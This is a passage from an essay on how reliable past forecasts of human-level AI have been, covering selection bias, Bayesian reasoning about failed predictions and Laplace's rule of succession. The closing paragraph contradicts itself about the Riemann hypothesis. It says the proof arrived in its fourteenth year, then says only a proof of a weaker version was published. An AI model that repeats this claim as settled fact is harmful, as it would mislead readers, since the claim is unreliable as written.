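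The difference may have been larger in the early years of AI. All six of the dataset's predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median wait in the whole dataset. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 64. But when Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field in 1972, the most common answer was that human-level machine intelligence was more than fifty years away, according to Müller and Bostrom, who reprint his results. That answer, which is rarely quoted, has been right so far.

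A list of dated predictions also leaves out people who don't give a date. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 participants answered a question about when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never". A list of only the predictions that name a year would include almost nothing from this group except the views of the other 23, who were more optimistic.

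Selection can make forecasters look better as well as worse. If twenty people each name a different year between 2027 and 2046, and the event happens in one of those years, one of them will have been exactly right. Journalists will interview that person and not the other nineteen. Testing whether that person has any skill requires a list of predictions compiled before the result. *2025 in AI predictions*, by jessicata, is such a list, although a compiler still has to choose which predictions to include. One reader found it more interesting than the predictions on Manifold, perhaps because of that selection.

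### From past failures to present doubt

The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident about a year. Experts' dates are often fifty years apart, so most of them must be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala point out that people become good at judging things when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. They recommend being much less certain about any date. This applies to late dates too, so someone who was sure that AI was a century away should take more seriously the possibility that it will arrive soon.

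Many people draw a different conclusion, which is that because earlier predictions failed, the event must still be far off. Suppose forecasters announce in every decade that AI will arrive within twenty years, whatever the state of the technology. Let *A* be the announcement and *N* the event that AI really is near. By Bayes' rule,

P(N | A) = P(A | N) × P(N) / [P(A | N) × P(N) + P(A | not N) × P(not N)].

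If forecasters are equally likely to make the announcement whether AI is near or far away, P(A | N) equals P(A | not N), and the right-hand side reduces to P(N). Someone who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that AI was near before hearing the announcement should still think so afterwards. They should lower their estimate only if forecasters made such announcements more often when AI was far away than when it was near.

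Technologies sometimes arrive after several predictions of them have failed. Kurzweil expected people to be using telephones that translate speech by 2009, but the first popular apps appeared only at the end of that year. In 2020 a reader of Armstrong's assessment said that people had begun to use translation apps in ordinary conversation only in the last few years. Kurzweil was about ten years early, but dismissing the idea as a fantasy in 2009 would have been a bigger mistake.

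Sceptics have a better argument in the passing of time itself. Turing was already discussing thinking machines in 1950, and 76 years have gone by without human-level AI in the strict sense. The mathematician Laplace proposed a rule for cases like this. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, and one knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen in the next *m* years is

m / (n + m + 1).

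With *n* = 76 and *m* = 10, the figure is about 11 per cent. Each year without the event lowers it a little, so those years count as evidence.

Laplace's rule assumes that one knows nothing else about the problem, and its estimates are only as good as that assumption. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, and suggested that its age was some evidence that a proof wasn't imminent. In 2012 the hypothesis was 153 years old, and the rule gave it about an 8 per cent chance of being settled in the next 14 years. The proof came in the fourteenth year, but events with an 8 per cent chance do happen, so the estimate may have been sensible in 2012. By October 2026, OpenAI had published a proof of a weaker version, and the problem's age was no longer the best evidence available.
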